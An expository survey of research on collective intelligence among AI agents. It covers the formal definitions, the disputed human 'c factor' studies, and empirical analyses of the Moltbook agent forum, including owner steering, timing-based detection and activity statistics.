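# Collective intelligence in societies of AI agents that act for people

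## What is a society of AI agents, and what would make it intelligent?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and sending messages. Whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent asked to find a flat can search the listings, write to landlords and arrange two viewings by the next day. An agent's owner is the person who sets it up and for whom it acts.

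Suppose the owner gives this agent an account on a forum where every other account also belongs to an agent. A few times a day it reads some of the new posts, comments on one, asks about an odd clause in a rental contract and saves what looks useful. Thousands of other agents do the same, each for somebody else. One such forum, Moltbook, opened in January 2026 and hosted more than two million agents by April, according to *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

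A society of agents is a lasting population of agents that can read and answer one another. The word "lasting" excludes a team that a developer starts for one job and shuts down afterwards. Li and colleagues set a stricter standard: the agents must start and answer conversations without a script, there must be enough of them for group dynamics, they must be able to respond to each other over several turns, and researchers must be able to see the logs. (The last condition serves the researchers; a society with closed logs would still be one.)

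A paired agent is one with access to a particular owner's instructions, accounts or preferences. Two paired agents that run on the same model can behave quite differently because they have different information, such as one owner's rent budget of 900 euros a month. When a paired agent does something surprising, the idea may have come from the model or from the owner.

Most systems in which several language models work together rely on designed coordination, meaning that a developer set the roles, channels or workflows in advance. In ChatDev, a system that writes software with a team of agents, the developers assign the roles, fix the order of turns and divide up the job beforehand. In bottom-up interaction, nobody outside the group assigns roles, turns or a common task, and whatever happens arises from the agents' own exchanges. On an open forum, for example, no agent has to read or answer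 a post. The line between the two is a little blurred in practice, since somebody wrote the forum's software and decided how comments nest and which posts appear first. But the difference matters for credit, because if a designed team does well, part of the achievement belongs to the person who drew up the plan.

### The inequality

Collective intelligence, as the term is used for agents, is a group's ability to reach results better than those of its best member working alone. Li and colleagues write this as

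$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_{i} f_i(x)$$

$x$ is the task, $n$ is the number of agents, and $f_i(x)$ is what agent $i$ produces working alone. The right-hand side is the best of these solo results. On the left, $g$ is what the group produces, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the structure of interaction, meaning who reads whom, in what order, how often, and how their messages are combined into one answer. Both sides must be measured on the same scale, such as the share of questions answered correctly. Li and colleagues also require, in words, that the group work without a predefined hierarchy or protocol. Without that condition, the inequality would also apply to designed teams.

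A small example shows how much a group's score can depend on $\mathcal{I}$. Three paired agents have to find a day when all their owners are free. Ana can do Monday, Tuesday or Thursday, Ben can do Tuesday, Wednesday or Friday, and Chloe can do Tuesday or Thursday, so only Tuesday suits all three. Each agent can open only its own owner's calendar. If they guess alone, Ana's and Ben's agents are right one time in three, and Chloe's is right half the time. If they post their free days and read each other's posts, they find Tuesday every time. The group then scores 1 and its best member alone scores 1/2, so the inequality holds.

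Suppose the agents and calendars are the same, but no agent can read the others' posts. Each agent posts its guess, and the owners pick one of the three at random. They get Tuesday with probability 7/18, or about 39%, which is worse than relying on Chloe's agent alone. Li and colleagues write that agents that never read each other's outputs are functionally equivalent to *n* independent agents, however capable each one is.

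$\mathcal{I}$ can also go wrong in subtler ways. Knowing that a thread has ten participants doesn't tell us whether all ten are arguing with one another or nine are commenting on the first post and ignoring each other. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls the second pattern a star and distinguishes it from real group discussion by how equally the members take part.

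On a single question with one right answer, a group can beat its best member only if every member would get it wrong alone. Researchers therefore usually compare average scores over a whole test, using the score of the strongest single agent on that test as the best-member baseline.

This baseline has a weakness, which another small calculation brings out. Take three agents that are each right 70% of the time and let them vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, so the group beats its best member although no agent has said a word to another. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, would file this under the wisdom of crowds, which aggregates independent judgments, and reserve collective intelligence for groups whose members interact and adjust to each other. The vote also costs three times as much computing as one answer. A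 single agent that answered three times and took its own majority would do just as well, under the same assumption of independence. (The assumption is generous. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and to the extent that their errors are correlated in this way, voting gains less.)

For this reason, *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test called collaboration gain, Γ. This is the group's performance divided by the best performance that one agent can reach with the same total resources. A value above 1 means that working together added something that extra computing alone would not have. In the voting example, Γ is exactly 1. A related measure, the equal-compute baseline, is the score of agents that use the same total computing effort but cannot communicate. Fan and colleagues admit that what counts as "the same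 resources" depends on the task. It may be tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), repeated attempts or calls to tools.

Whether the calendar group passes this test depends on whether a single agent could open all three calendars. If one could, it would also find Tuesday every time, and Γ would be 1. But Ben may not want to show his calendar to Ana's agent. Private information like this is probably the most common reason a society of paired agents could achieve something that no member can achieve alone, even if none of them is especially clever.

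### Where the idea comes from

Most of this work cites a study of people, *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), which used a method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A statistical technique, factor analysis, can condense these correlations into one general factor, which usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation in scores. Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups have such a factor too.

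The researchers tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources, and at the end played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others (the average correlation was 0.28). One factor, which they named *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation, and the next factor accounted for 18%. A group's score on *c* predicted its checkers result (the correlation was 0.52). The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar figures of 44% and 20% for the two factors.

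The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Over both studies, *c* correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated more strongly with the members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). The strongest of these correlations was with how much the number of speaking turns varied within a group (−0.41), so groups that shared the conversation more evenly tended to have a higher *c*. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the test of reading emotions.

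Other psychologists soon disputed the factor. Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six earlier samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They suspected that low effort by participants and the grouped structure of the data had inflated even that small share. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data did not support this suspicion, though they agreed that the measures needed work. In their own experiments, Bates and Gupta attributed about 80% of the differences between groups to the members' individual IQ, which is nearly the opposite of the 2010 result.

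Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) collected 19 samples in *g versus c*. Woolley and affiliated authors reproduced the factor, *c*, in every attempt, but every attempt by independent authors failed in part or completely. In the studies that measured it, *c* predicted performance on a further task moderately well (a correlation of 0.26), while average IQ hardly predicted it at all (0.06). That favours Woolley's side, but the IQ figure rests on only five samples, and about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

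In the same year, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gave the strongest defence of a general factor, which it found again in data from 22 studies, 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. The way a group worked together was about twice as important as individual skill for predicting that factor, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the authors work. However, *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that all 22 studies came from the same circle of researchers and used the same family of tests. In its own experiment with 29 student groups, two factors fitted the data better than one. The defenders have since refined their view too. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) re-examined a data set of the same size and found that a layered model with separate parts for memory,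 attention and reasoning fitted best.

Papers on societies of AI agents often treat the 2010 result as settled. Lu and colleagues, for instance, cite it for a correlation of about zero between group performance and members' IQ, although the published figure is small but positive. Independent teams have also had trouble reproducing its other findings. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that found no reliable link between group performance and either taking turns evenly or reading emotions. Interaction may well matter more than individual skill, but the human evidence for this is weaker than the 2010 result's fame suggests.

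The second caution is that *c* and the inequality measure different things. The factor *c* compares groups only with each other. A group could rank first among forty and still do worse than its best member would have alone, and the factor analysis would not show this. The review *Collective intelligence in teams* treats the general factor and "synergy", in which a team outperforms its members, as separate lines of research. Synergy can also be negative. Earlier experiments by Blanchard's group found that working in pairs increased decision errors most when the pairs were overconfident.

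### Emergence, conventions and institutions

Collective intelligence would be an emergent property of a society of agents. Philosophers sometimes mean more by "emergent", but here it means only that we cannot infer the property from testing each member alone. Cui and Yasseri similarly describe an emergent property as one that exists at the collective level and that the individual components lack. An emergent property does not require a group mind, and it can be harmful.

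Lu and colleagues simulated a game about contributing to a common pot, using simple rule-following players instead of language models. At the start, 5% of the players held a new norm. When players met in pairs, about 91% had adopted the norm after 500 rounds. When they met in threes and followed the majority, fewer than 2% had, but raising the starting share to 15% increased this to about 97%. Individual willingness to cooperate stayed above 89% under every arrangement, so testing the players one by one would not have revealed the difference. Because only the threes used a majority rule, the difference between pairs and threes may be due to that rule as well as to the geometry of the groups, which Lu and colleagues credit.

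A social mechanism is a repeated process, such as reputation, voting or reciprocity, through which many small interactions lead to a group outcome. On the forum with the rental contracts, an agent might build a reputation by giving a good answer, which other agents record in their memory so that they look for its posts first next time. After a few hundred rounds, most legal questions would reach a handful of competent agents, although nobody appointed them.

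Such a process can produce a convention, which is a shared choice that each member follows because the others do, even though another choice would have worked as well. For example, agents can write dates with the day or the month first, as long as they all do the same. An agent that deviates mostly inconveniences itself.

An institution is more demanding, because it needs a set of rules that outlasts single encounters and that the members uphold. A member would often gain by breaking the rules, so somebody has to notice the breach and respond. Suppose the agents on the forum agree to ignore, for a week, anyone who posts advertisements, and newcomers learn the rule and apply it after the founders have left. The agents would then have their own institution. A spam filter in the forum's code might reduce advertisements as much, but the company that runs the forum would be upholding the rule.

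### The hopeful thesis

In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), members of a research team at Google, make the most ambitious case for societies of this kind. They expect the next great advance in intelligence to come from many people and agents in combination. They argue against the old idea of the singularity, in which one machine improves itself until it surpasses everyone.

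Their first argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, without any improvement in the individual brain. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of it into institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

The second argument is based on how individual models reason. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In a study with other colleagues, Evans and Agüera y Arcas found that these chains contain something like a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections, and that strengthening this conversational pattern contributes to the models' accuracy. The models developed the pattern through training that rewarded only correct answers.

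The essay then suggests what people should build. One suggestion is "centaurs", mixed actors such as one person who directs many agents or one agent that serves many people. Another is agents that copy themselves when a problem is hard, hand subtasks to the copies and merge the results. The essay also proposes "institutional alignment", which would guide agents' behaviour through lasting roles like those in human societies. Evans and colleagues compare the usual method, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, to a parent correcting a child, and consider it unworkable for billions of agents. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Similarly, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, so that one power checks another.

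These arguments have limits. The historical one is an analogy, and it doesn't fully hold, because human institutions bring together people who know different things, whereas a million agents on the same model share most of what they know. The evidence from reasoning models is experimental, but it concerns a debate inside one model, where every voice can see the whole conversation. On an open forum, most agents never see most posts. The finding may even raise the standard that a society of separate agents has to meet, since it would have to outperform a stronger best member if a single model already contains a useful argument with itself.

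Evans and colleagues call Moltbook an embryonic glimpse, and they want disagreement and division of labour to be designed in. They do not claim that intelligence will appear wherever enough agents gather, so a forum where nothing clever happens would not refute them. Their thesis would have a much more serious problem if well-built agent institutions still performed worse than a single agent with the same computing budget.

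The idea has since gained ground. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) took it up in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, written in September for the DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's outlet for essays. They suggested that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents that satisfy the inequality, meaning that their collective capacities exceed those of any one model. Two months later, Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, listed better coordination among agents as one of four paths from general intelligence to superintelligence, along with larger models, new technical paradigms and AI that improves itself.

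In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) takes the other side. His introduction mentions the best-known case in favour of large groups, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents. Naam nevertheless finds that in the experiments so far, adding agents mainly adds speed, while the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He allows that better ways of dividing up problems could change this. For example, a thousand agents can close a thousand routine support tickets much faster than one agent can, but on Naam's view they may still be unable to close a ticket that none of them could close alone.

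## How much do the people behind the agents steer what happens?

Before we credit a society of agents with an idea, we have to know that the idea did not come from an agent's owner. This is hard to find out on Moltbook.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened the forum on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts and comment and vote on one another's posts, while people are only supposed to watch. Schlicht said an AI had written all the site's code. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released, under another name, in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer or a rented server, sends requests to a separate language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and can use the owner's files, browser and messaging apps.

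### One cycle, step by step

The owner first installs OpenClaw, picks a model and fills in a few text files. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) describes the main ones. SOUL.md, the persona file, sets the agent's character. USER.md holds the owner's name, time zone and interests, and HEARTBEAT.md lists the tasks the agent should do at intervals without being asked. The owner then connects the agent to Moltbook and claims it with a public post on X. Moltbook supplies another file, SKILL.md, which explains how to use the site and suggests topics.

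From then on, a background process wakes the agent on a schedule. Accounts of the interval differ. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenClaw's default as 30 minutes, whereas *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives a minimum of four hours between visits to Moltbook. Owners can change the setting. When the agent wakes, it receives a prompt to work through its checklist. It reads the feed, decides whether to post, comment, vote or do nothing, and sends any text to the site through a programming interface, which accepts requests from software without anyone opening a web page. Then it goes dormant until the next wake-up.

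Researchers can see what agents post on Moltbook, but *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that they cannot read the owners' files, which sit on private machines. They therefore cannot tell from a post alone whether the agent wrote it unprompted or its owner ordered it.

### How many people are there?

Moltbook's rules allowed each person one agent, according to the security news site teiss, but nothing enforced this. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes a badly configured database that let any visitor read and alter the site's data. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 agents per owner.

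That average is weak evidence about the typical owner. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that one researcher showed a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. If one script had created 500,000 of the 1.5 million, the remaining owners would have had an average of 59 each. When Luo and colleagues collected their data on 2 February, the site displayed about 1.6 million agents, but only 20,894 had ever posted.

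Registrations almost stopped after the first weeks, rising only from 2.85 million on 3 March to 2.90 million on 6 June. In June the site counted 206,839 of these agents, about 7%, as "human-verified", which apparently means that an owner had claimed them. A similar number, fewer than 200,000, took part in the society by posting or commenting. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 such agents by 29 March, and Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, found 181,585 by 15 June.

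Some of those still share an owner. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 13.7% of 27,270 agents showed at least one sign of coordination, such as identical posts under different names or names that differ only in a number. One of the signs, an agent commenting on its own post, is rather weak evidence of a common owner. The clearest case is in Li's data, where four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in about the first nine days, nearly all of theirs on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. The most plausible explanation is one operator running a script, although the comments were unusually varied.

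Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr for its Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) reported that a spokesperson praised the founders' idea of connecting agents through an "always-on directory". The forum stayed open under new terms of use. According to DigitalToday, these make users fully responsible for their agents' actions, whereas the old terms had made the AI responsible for what it posted. Owners still signed up through X, so the purchase did not at first bring stricter checks on who was behind an account.

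### The ways to steer an agent

Of the ways people can steer an agent, the persona file has the best experimental evidence. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent kept the default settings, and each of the others differed from it in the persona file, the model or the operating rules. The default agent averaged 92 words per message, while one with a terse, reserved persona averaged 9 and one built to explain things averaged 261. An agent with a persona designed for argument used about one phrase of disagreement every three sentences, compared with one every nine for the default agent.

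The choice of model mattered too, though less. With the default persona, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 216 words per message and GPT-5.4 wrote 96. GPT-5.4 posted in a single community, while the default agent, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, posted in eight. Each setting had only one agent, so chance may account for some of these differences. Length is also probably the easiest thing for a persona file to control. In another environment, a virtual island, *Is this machine playing?* (2026) removed the persona file from five agents and simplified their instructions. The range of their activities did not clearly change over 30 hours. A persona may affect how an agent talks more than what it does.

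Owners also influence their agents without meaning to. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents' posts with their owners' posts on X, using 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. On 37 of them, agents resembled their own owners more than chance would explain. The correlations were weak, with a median of about 0.07 and a maximum of 0.17, but even the same person's style on two platforms correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15. Agents without a public biography also resembled their owners, which the researchers take as a sign that agents pick up habits from everyday work with their owners. That is plausible, but these agents may still have detailed persona files on their owners' computers.

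Owners often keep steering their agents after setting them up. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners whose agents' posts stayed varied tended to feed them broad, personal material and to replace it when the posts became repetitive. Owners of more ordinary agents also noticed the repetition but cared less about it. How often owners intervened did not by itself distinguish the two groups. An owner can also tell the agent what to post, in which case the agent chooses at most the wording.

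Finally, a person could skip the agent. Wiz found that a person could publish a post in an agent's name with a basic web request, and that the site couldn't check whether an AI had written it. During the exposure, anyone could also have taken over any account or rewritten existing posts. In February, Moltbook added a puzzle in garbled text that a language model can solve faster than a person. The puzzle stops someone who types everything by hand, but not someone who has a chatbot solve it and then posts their own text. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got around agent verification to run spam campaigns.

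### Can the timing of posts reveal a person?

Within days of the launch, screenshots of agents founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and declaring humanity obsolete spread around the world. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, found that several of them could be traced to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. This is good evidence about those screenshots, but not about the other posts on the same themes.

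Li tried to answer the question for the whole forum. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, the argument goes, and an owner who gives orders on a whim should disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average time between an agent's posts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those times. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 55,932 agents active in the first two weeks, 9,838 had posted the necessary five times. The method classed 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left 29.9% undecided.

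The weakness of this measure is that automatic agents can post irregularly too. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts on each visit with probability $p$. Its CoV is then $\sqrt{1-p}$, which falls below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three visits in four. An agent that posts on half of its visits scores 0.71 and is classed as undecided, although no human intervened. An agent running on OpenClaw on a laptop might post every half hour from 9:00 to 16:30 each day, then stop while the laptop sleeps. Its fifteen gaps of half an hour and one of 16.5 hours give a CoV of about 2.6, which puts it in the study's most "human" category.

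In *Form Without Function* (2026), 99 of the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of the data were irregular by this measure, but the study concluded that they were automated because their median gaps were under four minutes. The reverse error is also possible, since an owner can dictate every opinion in a persona file and leave the posting to the schedule. Timing therefore cannot show where an idea came from, even if it may show who triggered the post.

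No one had a set of posts with known origins on which to measure the error rate, so Li relied on a natural experiment. After the security breach, the forum closed and cancelled every agent's login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li infers that the agents run by people came back first. But every agent needed a person to log it in again, so an early return shows only that the owner was attentive. Elsewhere in the study, Li contradicts this account by writing that the regular agents resumed first. Li also says the closure lasted 44 hours, but the stated dates are 68 hours apart, and the data include comments from 2 February, when the site should have been offline. In an author's note, Li says that the work took under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain.

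The study's best-known result is about where six viral themes came from. For each theme, Li found the first post that contained certain keywords, examined the timing of that author's posts, and measured how far the theme's share of posts fell after the closure.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Share fell by a factor of | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5 | human |
| "Crustafarianism", a lobster religion | irregular | 2.9 | human |
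| Cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.5 | human |
| Hostility to humans | undecided | 7.2 | human |
| "My human" | unknown | 3.9 | suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | unknown | 1.6 | mixed |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence because only four of the agents that started the themes had a timing score. If we drew four agents at random from those with a score, there would be a 51% chance that none was autonomous ($0.847^4$). The fall after the closure is also ambiguous, since fashions can fade without anyone withdrawing support. And a keyword search finds the first mention of a theme, which need not be the post that others copied. The conclusion about "my human" is more convincing, because the phrase appears in the suggested topics for agents in Moltbook's own SKILL.md file.

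Luo and colleagues also looked for other signs of human involvement, such as few posts at night and long silences. They counted an agent as a possible puppet if it met at least three of four criteria, and 8.8% of their sample did. By comparison, 20.1% of the sample exceeded the CoV threshold of 1. This is lower than the other study's 54.8% mainly because the sample includes agents with too few posts to measure. About half of the 4,197 measurable agents exceeded the threshold, so the two studies' timing results are similar, though it is still unclear what the timing means.

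They also argue that posting was mostly automatic because it was spread almost evenly over the day, scoring 0.984 where 1 is perfectly even. But a forum with 55% of its posts in just six hours could still score 0.94. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports about that share of posts in a slightly longer period. People in different time zones would also even out the total. Price and colleagues concluded that public traces alone cannot show how much of the activity was prompted and how much was autonomous, which seems right for the methods tried so far.

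### Three readings

There are three readings of the viral posts. The first is that they were real agent behaviour, with agents reading one another and developing themes that no owner had asked for. The second is that people staged the posts through their agents. The third is that the agents reproduced patterns from their training data, which contains many forum posts and much science fiction about machines becoming conscious. The programmer Simon Willison took this third view of the more dramatic posts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, also ask whether the talk of consciousness was reflection or a pattern from training.

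The readings can all be true of one post, so no single answer will fit the whole forum. An owner might ask for a religion, the model might add prophets and scripture from its training, and another agent might then join without anyone telling it to. The lobster imagery was hardly spontaneous, since people had already given OpenClaw a lobster theme.

Records from the owners' side would separate the first two readings. If a volunteer's log shows every prompt the agent received before a post, we can see whether the theme was in a prompt, in the persona file or only in the feed. Researchers could also run a hundred agents of their own, prompting half by hand and leaving the other half to the schedule. An analyst who doesn't know which is which would then sort them by timing, which would give the method its first error rate. Li recommends controlled experiments of this kind.

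Researchers could test for replay by giving copies of the same agents an empty forum, or a feed that doesn't mention the theme. If isolated copies invent lobster churches about as often as connected ones, contact with other agents explains little. If the theme appears mainly in agents that have read about it, and spreads further when they meet more believers, then interaction explains part of the spread, even if a person wrote the first post. A comparison with human users would also help. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how agents on Moltbook make claims about their identity, names the lack of one as its most important gap and suggests applying the same coding to a Reddit forum on machine learning.

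## Which patterns of human society appear among agents?

Researchers can compare Moltbook with Reddit or Twitter on simpler measures than claims about identity, such as how many comments a post attracts, how soon interest in it fades and how often a reply gets an answer. The approach goes back to 2023, when Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated town and watched them organise events and form relationships. They built the town to encourage sociable behaviour, whereas researchers studying Moltbook can only observe.

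*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents over the forum's first eight months. The researchers first removed the threads that spam bots had flooded. Those threads made up 0.8% of posts but held about 10 million comments, half of all those stored. Any statistic about this forum therefore depends a good deal on what the researcher counts as spam.

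### Heavy tails and fading attention

A quantity has a heavy tail if very large values, though rare, turn up far more often than a bell curve would allow. Height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult. Comments per post have a heavy one. Above 100 comments, the share of Moltbook posts with at least $x$ comments falls roughly as a power law,

$$P(X \ge x) \propto x^{-(\alpha - 1)}$$

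with $\alpha = 2.22$. Each tenfold rise in comments therefore makes posts about 17 times rarer. Of 1,000 posts with at least 100 comments, about 60 would have at least 1,000, and three or four would have at least 10,000. For Reddit, the exponent is 1.7 to 1.9. At 1.8, the corresponding numbers would be about 160 and 25, so giant threads are somewhat rarer among agents. (Over the full eight months, a curve that drops faster at the far end fits better than a pure power law, so even three or four may be too many.)

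Attention to posts also fades on Moltbook much as it does on Twitter. De Marzo and colleagues measured the percentage by which a post's comment count grows in half an hour. On Twitter, this kind of growth falls in inverse proportion to the post's age, so at ten hours it is a tenth of what it was at one hour. On Moltbook it falls slightly faster, to about a seventeenth over the same period. Posts from seven different months followed nearly the same curve, so the pattern was not specific to the launch.

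Agents differ from people in how upvotes relate to discussion. On Reddit, average upvotes rise roughly in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook, they rise sublinearly, meaning less than in proportion, as the number of comments to the power of 0.79. If posts with 10 comments average 5 upvotes, then posts with 100 comments average about 31 upvotes instead of 50, and posts with 1,000 comments average about 190 instead of 500. This pattern would not appear if agents simply upvoted less often than people. At half the human rate, for example, the three averages would be 2.5, 25 and 250, still in proportion to the number of comments.

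De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected them all. Downvotes are too rare to matter, at 0.31% of votes. The author's reputation predicts upvotes but barely changes the effect of thread size. The exponent stayed near 0.67 when the researchers compared posts of the same age, from one to three days, so the cause is not that votes stop arriving before comments do. The exponent was also slightly lower in friendlier threads, so quarrels do not explain the pattern.

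These tests don't rule out the possibility that a few persistent commenters make threads long. An agent can comment on a post many times but can presumably upvote it only once, so comments would then grow faster than upvotes. Plotting upvotes against the number of different commenters would show whether this is right.

### Why a matching curve is weak evidence

Heavy tails often accompany fame, friendship and fashion among people, but much simpler processes also produce them, so finding heavy tails among agents doesn't show that agents have anything similar. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied a small public wiki on which agents from OpenAI's tests had left notes for one another. They simulated newcomers that start a new page with probability 0.26 and otherwise pick, at random, one of the last 100 lines in the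 list of recent edits. The simulation did not model quality, prestige or purpose, yet 2.8% of its pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. This happens because each edit puts a page back at the top of the list, where the next newcomer is more likely to pick it.

Moltbook's feed can rank posts by score, so a similar loop probably operates there. The forum's rules also shape the curves. *Form Without Function* reports that one community, "general", held 63% of all posts in the first 40 days. Much of this was spam, but every example of how to post in Moltbook's instructions also used "general", so the distribution alone doesn't show that agents prefer popular communities.

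Another similarity between agent and human discussions, in the shape of their threads, is even closer but just as misleading. Human threads that are deep for their size tend to be narrow, where depth is the longest chain of replies and width is the largest number of comments at any one level. De Marzo and colleagues found the same inverse relation on Moltbook, with a slope of −0.97. But a slope near −1 appears whenever depth times width roughly equals the number of comments. Threads that branch at random can meet this condition by growing in both directions, so that one with 100 times as many comments is ten times deeper and ten times wider. On Moltbook, a thread with 100 times as many comments is only about 1.6 times deeper and nearly 160 times wider, because agents keep adding comments directly under the post.

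A finding is less open to this objection if the researchers compared it with a baseline without the supposed cause, or if they could observe one agent reacting to another. Much of the disagreement about Moltbook comes from differences in whether studies had either kind of evidence.

### Reward and local norms

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents through the first month and concluded that the agents respond to reward, settle on local norms and enforce them. To test the response to reward, they measured the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma (points earned from votes) and about 35% towards the middle of the karma ranking.

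Feng and colleagues don't report what chance alone would produce. If the best post fell at a random place in an agent's history, an agent with three posts would on average publish a third of them after it, and one with hundreds of posts would publish almost half. Agents with a lot of karma probably post more, so the number of posts alone may explain most of the decline from 60% to 35%. The remaining ten points or so could be a response to reward, or could arise because the forum was busiest at its launch, so agents' best posts tended to be early ones.

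The study also found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their own profile descriptions after their best post than before it. But similarity was falling over time anyway, from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by the seventh. In addition, 96% of all posts on 9 February were short lines of code posted to create tokens under a scheme called "mbc-20". An agent that joined the scheme would seem to have drifted from its persona regardless of how many upvotes it received.

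Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, supplied a baseline for this kind of question. They define socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that sustained interaction brings about, beyond the drift that would have occurred anyway. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether the next ten posts moved towards the successful ones. A language model turned each post into a list of numbers, so that the distance $d$ between two lists represents a difference in meaning. The measure is

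$$NP = \big[d(\text{next}, \text{worst}) - d(\text{now}, \text{worst})\big] - \big[d(\text{next}, \text{best}) - d(\text{now}, \text{best})\big]$$

where "now" and "next" are the averages of the two sets of ten posts. A positive value means that the agent moved away from what failed and towards what succeeded. The researchers then shuffled the scores among the ten posts and calculated the measure again, to see what it looks like when feedback has no influence. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, and both centred on zero.

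Direct contact had no visible effect either. After agents commented on a post, their own writing was no closer in meaning to that post than to a random post from the same day. Their writing also did not move towards the forum's average content. The most influential accounts changed from day to day, so the forum had no lasting leaders.

This is better evidence than the count of posts after a success because it has baselines. The two results are compatible, since an agent could post more often without changing its subject. But the test could miss a weak influence, because two broad distributions can overlap almost completely and still differ slightly on average. It also measures what a post is about, so it would probably miss an agent that had only copied another's way of writing dates. Controlled experiments do find that agents pick up small conventions like this from one another.

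The case for local norms rests on two pieces of evidence, one much stronger than the other. In the first, Feng and colleagues took 189 communities with at least 100 posts each, grouped each community's posts into clusters of similar texts, and had a language model judge whether the ten posts closest to the centre of each cluster followed a clear norm. In 130 communities (68.8%), at least one cluster did. But these ten posts are almost certain to resemble each other, because the method groups similar posts together. One script, or many agents on the same model, could produce such a cluster without any agent following another's example.

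The complaints about mbc-20 are more convincing. In communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, the researchers found 886 posts that discussed the scheme, and 305 of these complained about it, for instance because code was crowding out conversation. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that had both received the token posts and discussed them, and in 30 of the 60 that had only discussed them. Here agents object to something that other agents did, and the text names the offence, so the finding doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. (As elsewhere on Moltbook, an owner may have prompted some of the objections.)

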